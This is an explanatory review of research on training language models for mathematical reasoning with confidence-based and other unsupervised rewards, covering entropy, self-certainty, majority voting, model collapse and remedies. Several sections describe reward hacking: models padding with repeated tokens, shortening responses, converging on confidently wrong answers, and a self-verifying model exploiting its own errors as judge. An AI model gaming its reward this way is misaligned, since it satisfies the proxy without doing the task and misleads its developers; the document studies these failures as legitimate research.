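Responses became too short when the reward was the probability of the whole response, because each extra token lowers that probability. A 20-token response with a probability of 0.8 per token scores 0.012, while a 200-token response with a probability of 0.95 per token scores 0.00004, even though the model is more confident in each token. The model can therefore gain more by leaving out reasoning steps than by improving them.

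Training on mean token entropy or mean log-probability led to repetition. Averaging removes the penalty on length, but it also lets predictable tokens offset uncertain ones. Suppose ten tokens have a total entropy of 2.8 nats, for a mean of 0.28. If the model adds ten repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the total rises to 2.9 but the mean falls to 0.145. With 100 such tokens, the mean falls to 0.035, even though the original ten are as uncertain as before. Repetition is an easy way to produce predictable tokens because, as Holtzman and colleagues found, each repeat of a phrase makes the next one more probable.

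Models trained on self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He and colleagues' explanation for voting is convincing, since a reward for the final answer gives no direct advantage to short or repetitive text. They suggest that self-certainty led to a slower decline because it measures distance from a uniform distribution. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so highly predictable padding can still raise it, and two of the models Lu and colleagues trained on it did collapse.

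*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) tested the role of length more directly. One reward was minus the number of tokens. Another added up the collision probability at each position, which is the chance that two draws from the next-token distribution would be the same. This probability is always positive, so every extra token raises the reward. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks at the point in training where validation accuracy was highest.

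| Reward | Effect of an extra predictable token | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Correct answer | none | 51.0 | 62.6 |
| Minus summed entropy | slightly lower reward | 52.2 | 60.7 |
| Minus mean entropy | higher reward | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Minus length | lower reward | 52.7 | 63.1 |
| Summed collision probability | much higher reward | collapsed | collapsed |

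Both models lost accuracy from the start when trained on collision probability, as expected from the formula. The length penalty did best overall, even though it doesn't measure confidence. Much of summed entropy's benefit may therefore come from favoring short responses, which can help these models finish within the length limit.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu report that all the unsupervised rewards eventually led to collapse, including the length penalty. A model can maximise that reward by writing nothing. Any reward that a model can keep raising without being right therefore risks collapse, whether or not it is based on confidence.

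### Losing the habit of checking

Responses can also get worse without becoming obviously broken. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained several models on 7,500 MATH problems and found that accuracy generally declined after about 20 updates. They attribute this to the loss of 14 transition words, including "but", "wait", "maybe" and "check". The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in per cent and how often these words appeared when self-certainty was the reward.

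| Model | Measure | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Transition words | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Transition words | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
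| Qwen3-4B | Transition words | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The timing of the collapse varied with the model and the reward. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at step 40 for Qwen3-1.7B and step 60 for Qwen3-4B. Training Qwen2.5-3B on mean log-probability broke down within the first 20 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been pretrained on far more mathematics, was still improving after 80 steps of training on self-certainty.

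One of their examples shows how fewer checks could help at first and then do harm. The problem is to find the remainder when a polynomial is divided by x² − 1, and the correct answer is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found this answer after about 2,800 tokens but kept going back and forth over how to write it until it reached the length limit. After 40 updates on token entropy, the model gave a short, correct solution. After 80, it set up the calculation correctly but added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x as −5x and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

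The explanation is plausible, because Cheng and colleagues found that self-checking and error correction tend to occur where entropy is high, and Kim and colleagues showed that blocking expressions of doubt lowers accuracy. But changes in word frequency don't explain the whole decline. Qwen3-4B used transition words as often at step 80 as at step 20, yet its accuracy had fallen by five points. High entropy alone doesn't prevent collapse either, since He and colleagues report that base models tend to collapse sooner than fine-tuned models from the same family, despite having higher entropy.

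### Entropy under verifiable rewards

Entropy also falls when the reward comes from correct answers, but accuracy then rises. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy. The results closely fitted the curve

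R = −a·e^H + b

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy would be 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. The curve describes a model that trades entropy for accuracy and can go no further once its entropy is gone.

The two kinds of training can look alike if you watch only entropy. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.40, the right answer B with 0.30 and another wrong answer C with 0.30. The next table shows three full steps of He et al.'s update formula with β = 1, when the reward goes to either the majority answer or the right one.

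| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) | Entropy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Majority-vote reward | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

Entropy drops sharply in both cases, but accuracy falls to 3% in one and rises to 90% in the other. A verifiable reward also gives no credit for repetition or a constant answer unless the result is right, so the shortcuts that raise confidence rewards don't raise this one.

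Losing entropy has drawbacks even when models are trained on verifiable rewards. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy in this kind of training were also more poorly calibrated. Cui and colleagues developed two methods that slow the loss of entropy by limiting updates on the tokens most responsible for it. These methods improved on ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one, according to *Recipe*, a guide to the methods from the reinforcement learning library verl.

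GRPO's limits on each update can lower entropy even when rewards are random, so a fall in entropy does not necessarily reflect learning. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, describes some runs where low entropy accompanied useful sharpening and others where entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. It recommends reading entropy together with validation accuracy, which requires at least some problems with known answers.

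## Conditions and remedies that keep confidence tied to correctness

Some runs trained on internal rewards collapsed within 20 updates, while others kept improving for hundreds. Lu and colleagues construct an example that helps explain the difference. In it, a model's first token determines its answer to a single question. Before training, the model gives a wrong answer B with probability 0.80, the right answer C with probability 0.19, and another wrong answer W with probability 0.01. Lu and colleagues assume that the model writes its most confident text after W and its least confident text after B. Training on mean self-certainty then multiplies the odds of C against B by e^θ and the odds of W against B by e^(2θ), where θ grows throughout training.

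The model's greedy answer changes from B to C when θ passes 1.44 and from C to W when θ passes 2.94, so it goes from wrong to right and back to wrong. Self-certainty keeps rising during the final decline. If W had started at 0.0001, C would have stayed ahead until θ reached 7.55. So confidence training can help for a long time if the model's most confident mistakes are rare at the start. The choice of model and task affects how rare they are, while most remedies either reduce the reward for those mistakes or limit the training.

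### Base and instruction-tuned models

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues found that internal rewards improved base models but made an instruction-tuned model worse. They attribute the difference to entropy, which is higher in base models. To test this, they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

blended weights = r · (instruction-tuned weights) + (1 − r) · (base weights)

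They then trained each blend on self-certainty.

| Instruction-tuned share, r | Starting entropy | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | little or no gain |

The results fit this explanation, but blending the weights changes entropy and also passes on some of the instruction-tuned model's ability to put its answer in the right place. Since Qwen2.5-3B's early gains came almost entirely from better formatting, a model that already follows the format has little left to gain, whatever its entropy. Scaling down the instruction-tuned model's logits would be a cleaner test, because it raises entropy without removing anything the model has learned.

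He et al. seem to contradict this finding, because their tuned models outlasted base models when trained on majority votes. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses for which the vote gives the same reward as an answer key would. It fell almost to zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

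The two findings are compatible because one concerns how much a model gains and the other how long it can train before breaking down. Zhang and colleagues' results show both. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B first gained 5.9 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost 1.5. From step 20 to step 80, they declined by similar amounts, 12.9 and 12.5 points. The instruction-tuned model seems to have gone through the same decline without the initial gain in formatting. It also trained for longer before breaking down under the other two rewards. With mean log-probability, training broke down within 20 steps for the base model but only after step 60 for the instruction-tuned one.

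Experience with mathematical reasoning seems to protect Qwen models from collapse better than general instruction tuning does. In He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached complete agreement among its answers by step 180, just as the base model did. The distilled model and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, did not. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still scored 67.0% on MATH-500 after 80 steps, up from 53.2% at the start. Some of that gain was probably formatting, because before this training the model solved only 26.5% of the much easier GSM8K problems.

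### Qwen and Llama

Llama models did worse even after similar tuning. Zhang, Cheng and Chu found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost accuracy from the start under every unsupervised reward they tried, although training on correct answers raised its average accuracy from 24.9% to 26.4%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from an average of 43.9% to at most 44.7% before collapsing rapidly, while training on correct answers raised it to 47.4%.

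He and colleagues report that every Llama variant they tested eventually collapsed under majority voting, with the base model failing first and the instruction-tuned one last. Qwen3 was more stable than the older Qwen2.5. These comparisons can't separate the effect of a model's architecture from that of its training data, since the families differ in both.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical training outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that larger models learn the errors in the reward faster.

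### Tasks outside mathematics

Confidence should help least on tasks where the most common answer is not especially likely to be right. For example, when Agarwal and colleagues had a model predict a person's values, entropy minimisation raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

The model's confidence may reflect broad patterns of values in its pretraining text. For example, a model might confidently expect a churchgoer to hold conservative views because many do, even if this person's earlier statements suggest otherwise. Lower entropy would only strengthen that expectation.

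The experiment doesn't establish that the task caused the failure. Agarwal and colleagues don't report a model trained on correct answers for comparison, so improving on the task may have been hard with any reward. They also used an instruction-tuned model, and Zhang and colleagues found that such a model didn't improve under internal rewards even on mathematics.

Results on code depend on the method. EM-FT raised accuracy on LeetCode problems from 26.1% to 28.3% but lowered it on LiveCodeBench from 18.4% to 17.2%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that LiveCodeBench's regularly updated problems differ too much from the pretraining data. But EM-RL-token raised accuracy on the same benchmark to 24.5%, so unfamiliar problems can't be the whole explanation.

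Gains from training on mathematics also transferred to some science questions. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics with their own confidence-based method. Accuracy rose from 12.9% to 39.1% on TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, and from 12.1% to 19.8% on SciBench, which has university-level problems. On ScienceQA, which has school science questions, it rose only from 38.8% to 40.2%. Training on correct answers to the same mathematics problems didn't help on ScienceQA either, so this limit isn't specific to confidence-based training.

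### The number of training problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes using random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

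Researchers have proposed that training on a small set of problems makes the model adjust its answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems. The proposal is plausible because a model can reach full agreement on 32 problems by learning 32 answers. With thousands of problems, it is easier to learn one habit that produces agreement everywhere, such as always giving the same answer.

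Small training sets may also avoid collapse because GRPO learns nothing from a problem once all the responses to it agree. The model reached nearly complete agreement on the 32 problems, so little training signal remained. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the responses still disagree. If this explanation is right, small sets end the optimisation early but do not make the reward more reliable.

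Small sets suit test-time training. He and colleagues tried it on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy on those problems rose and then stabilised. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. When they trained on DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as it usually does.

### Model Collapse Step

A model whose confidence is a good guide to correctness should train longer on its own majority votes before collapsing. He and colleagues use the timing of collapse to predict which models will benefit most from verifiable rewards. Their measure, Model Collapse Step, is the first training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Accuracy falls that low only when nearly every response gives the same wrong answer, because wrong responses that lose the vote correctly receive no reward.

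Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those with later collapse steps generally improved more on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO-17k with correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of how much a model could improve.

A faster version of the test updates the model after every problem in a batch. In this version, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, in roughly the same order as under the normal settings. The large gap between the first three models and the other four could produce most of the correlation, so the measure may be less useful for choosing between two similar models.

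The runs total 662 steps and generate 1.19 billion tokens, with 32 problems per step, eight responses per problem and 7,000 tokens per response. Training all seven models on correct answers would take 6.66 billion tokens, 5.6 times as many. With 64 problems per step, the paper's default, the ratio would be only 2.8.

Reward accuracy, as He and colleagues define it, compares each reward with an answer key, so measuring it requires correct answers, although they say it doesn't. The training itself needs no key. Without one, a developer could watch for complete agreement among the responses as a warning sign, but the responses might also agree because the model had solved the problems.

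### Selective internal feedback

Lu and colleagues designed Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) to make self-certainty safer as a reward, after two models trained on mean self-certainty collapsed to zero accuracy. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 at step 30 to 61.5 at step 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero.

A high mean can come from a few extremely confident stretches, so SIF requires a response to be more confident across most of its tokens:

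1. It sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty and averages them in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the most to the least certain.
2. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't. With eight eligible responses, it has to beat six of the other seven.
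4. Training ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and any problem on which all eligible responses earn the same reward.

The table gives average accuracy (%) on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks after one pass through the MATH training problems. The SIF scores come from the end of training, while the other trained models' scores come from the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy.

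| Model | Untrained | Mean self-certainty | Majority vote | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF did better than mean self-certainty on all three models, even though it didn't use validation problems to choose when to stop. On both Qwen models, it also beat training on correct answers, which is surprising because its reward contains no information about correctness. Formatting, response length or a poorly tuned baseline could contribute to that lead.

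Lu and colleagues tested two other recent methods. SCOPE, which weights votes by the confidence of individual reasoning steps, averaged 25.8%, 35.4% and 44.0% on the three models. Vigor uses the size of the gradient that a response produces in the model's weights, corrected for length. It helped both Qwen models but left Llama with an average of 21.6%, below its untrained score.

The comparison between windows seems to matter more than the simpler parts of SIF. When Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest mean self-certainty, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. When they kept the original reward and randomly discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of responses, final accuracy was 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%, respectively.

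SIF probably delays collapse without removing its cause, because a response can still earn the reward by being confidently wrong. Padding can also raise a response's score. If a 1,000-token response gains another 1,000 tokens, all more certain than any it already had, nine of the ten windows have higher averages and the window with the 100 least certain tokens stays the same, so the padded version beats the original by nine windows to none.

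Training with SIF already shows signs of a decline. Accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end, compared with a fall from 68.6% to 24.6% with mean self-certainty. The share of each response taken up by its most frequent word also rose slightly, from 9.4% to 10.1%. These runs lasted only 115 steps, and Lu and colleagues don't guarantee stability beyond that.

Test-time training with SIF for 80 steps on seven benchmarks raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's pass@1 by an average of 13.2 points and its pass@8 by 4.8. The rise in pass@8 is encouraging because heavy sharpening would tend to lower it, though better formatting could account for some of the increase.

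### Length penalties

Zhang, Cheng and Chu show that the effect of a confidence reward depends heavily on how it treats length. When they used summed collision probability, which rises with every extra token, every model collapsed from the start. Summing the logarithm of this probability instead raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 41.0% to 59.9%.

Two possible rewards sum either the collision probability or its logarithm over the tokens in a response. Both increase when the model is more confident at each token, but they have opposite effects on length. With two possible tokens at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the collision probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and its natural logarithm is −0.20. An extra token therefore adds 0.82 to the first reward but lowers the second by 0.20. Using the logarithm removes the incentive to pad the response, and that incentive is a direct cause of collapse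 into repetition.

Responses in these experiments could have at most 4,000 tokens, and Zhang, Cheng and Chu suspect that the penalty on length alone did best because it got the model to finish within that limit. When they doubled the limit, its lead over summed entropy shrank from 2.4 points to 0.1, which supports this explanation. With the original limit, the length penalty also led on the DeepMath training problems, with 66.0% against 64.0% for summed entropy and 53.3% for mean entropy.

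A length penalty removes the incentive to repeat but only delays collapse, so it is most useful for a short period of training on a model that writes more than it needs to.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu also offer a geometric account of success and failure. They tracked the entropy of individual tokens during training and sorted the tokens into three groups. Digits and operators had low entropy, words such as "so" and "therefore" had medium, and words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" had high. The average entropy of each group gives one coordinate, so a model's progress traces a path through three-dimensional space. They measured the volume of the smallest convex shape enclosing the paths for different prompts.

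Successful runs stayed within a compact region. When Qwen3-8B collapsed under summed collision probability, the volume covered by its paths shrank to 0.006. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed under summed entropy, its paths spread over a volume of 8.125. The volume therefore distinguishes a model that has stopped varying its text from one whose text has become erratic.

The account describes these failures better than it explains them. The paths cover successful runs only up to their best validation accuracy, before those runs also collapse, so the comparison can't show what eventually goes wrong. The account also doesn't give a volume at which a developer should stop training. Zhang, Cheng and Chu acknowledge that their "reasoning manifold" is mainly a metaphor and has no strict mathematical definition.

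### Checking the answer itself

A reward avoids the main cause of collapse if the model can raise it only by producing better answers. Some tasks allow this without an answer key because a solution is much easier to check than to find. He et al. tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a valid solution, and anyone can check it from the puzzle alone.

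Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and compared three rewards. The first was mean log-probability. The second came from a program that calculates the expression and checks the rules. For the third, self-verification, the model received its own solution with a list of checks and answered "True" or "False".

The self-verification reward in He and colleagues' paper was almost certainly the model's own verdict, with the program used to measure accuracy. The description is ambiguous because it also mentions the program's scoring function, but He and colleagues plot the self-verification reward separately from the true one and call it the proxy used in training. They classify it as an external reward, although only the rules and the target come from outside the model.

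Self-verification led to higher accuracy than mean log-probability on both models. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. They then recovered and stayed correct more than half the time, while true performance kept rising. The recovery is a good sign, but the verdicts still contain many errors, which the model could exploit again in longer training.

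The method also depends on how well the model can follow the checking instructions. The post-trained Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model improved with only one. Self-verification replaces confidence in an answer's wording with a more relevant judgement, but a model that can't reliably check its own work still produces bad rewards.

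A program that checks the expression doesn't have this weakness, and for Countdown it takes almost no compute to run. He and colleagues list other tasks with similar checks. A program can test a proposed integral numerically at several points, run code against tests or check a formal proof. Such checks remove the incentive to become confidently wrong if they cover everything the task requires, but code can pass a few weak tests and still be incorrect.

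He and colleagues also describe methods that take their rewards from existing text. The model reasons about a passage, predicts what comes next and earns a reward if its prediction matches the original. This needs no human labels and applies to far more subjects than puzzles or code, but the model can also earn rewards for reproducing mistakes in the text.
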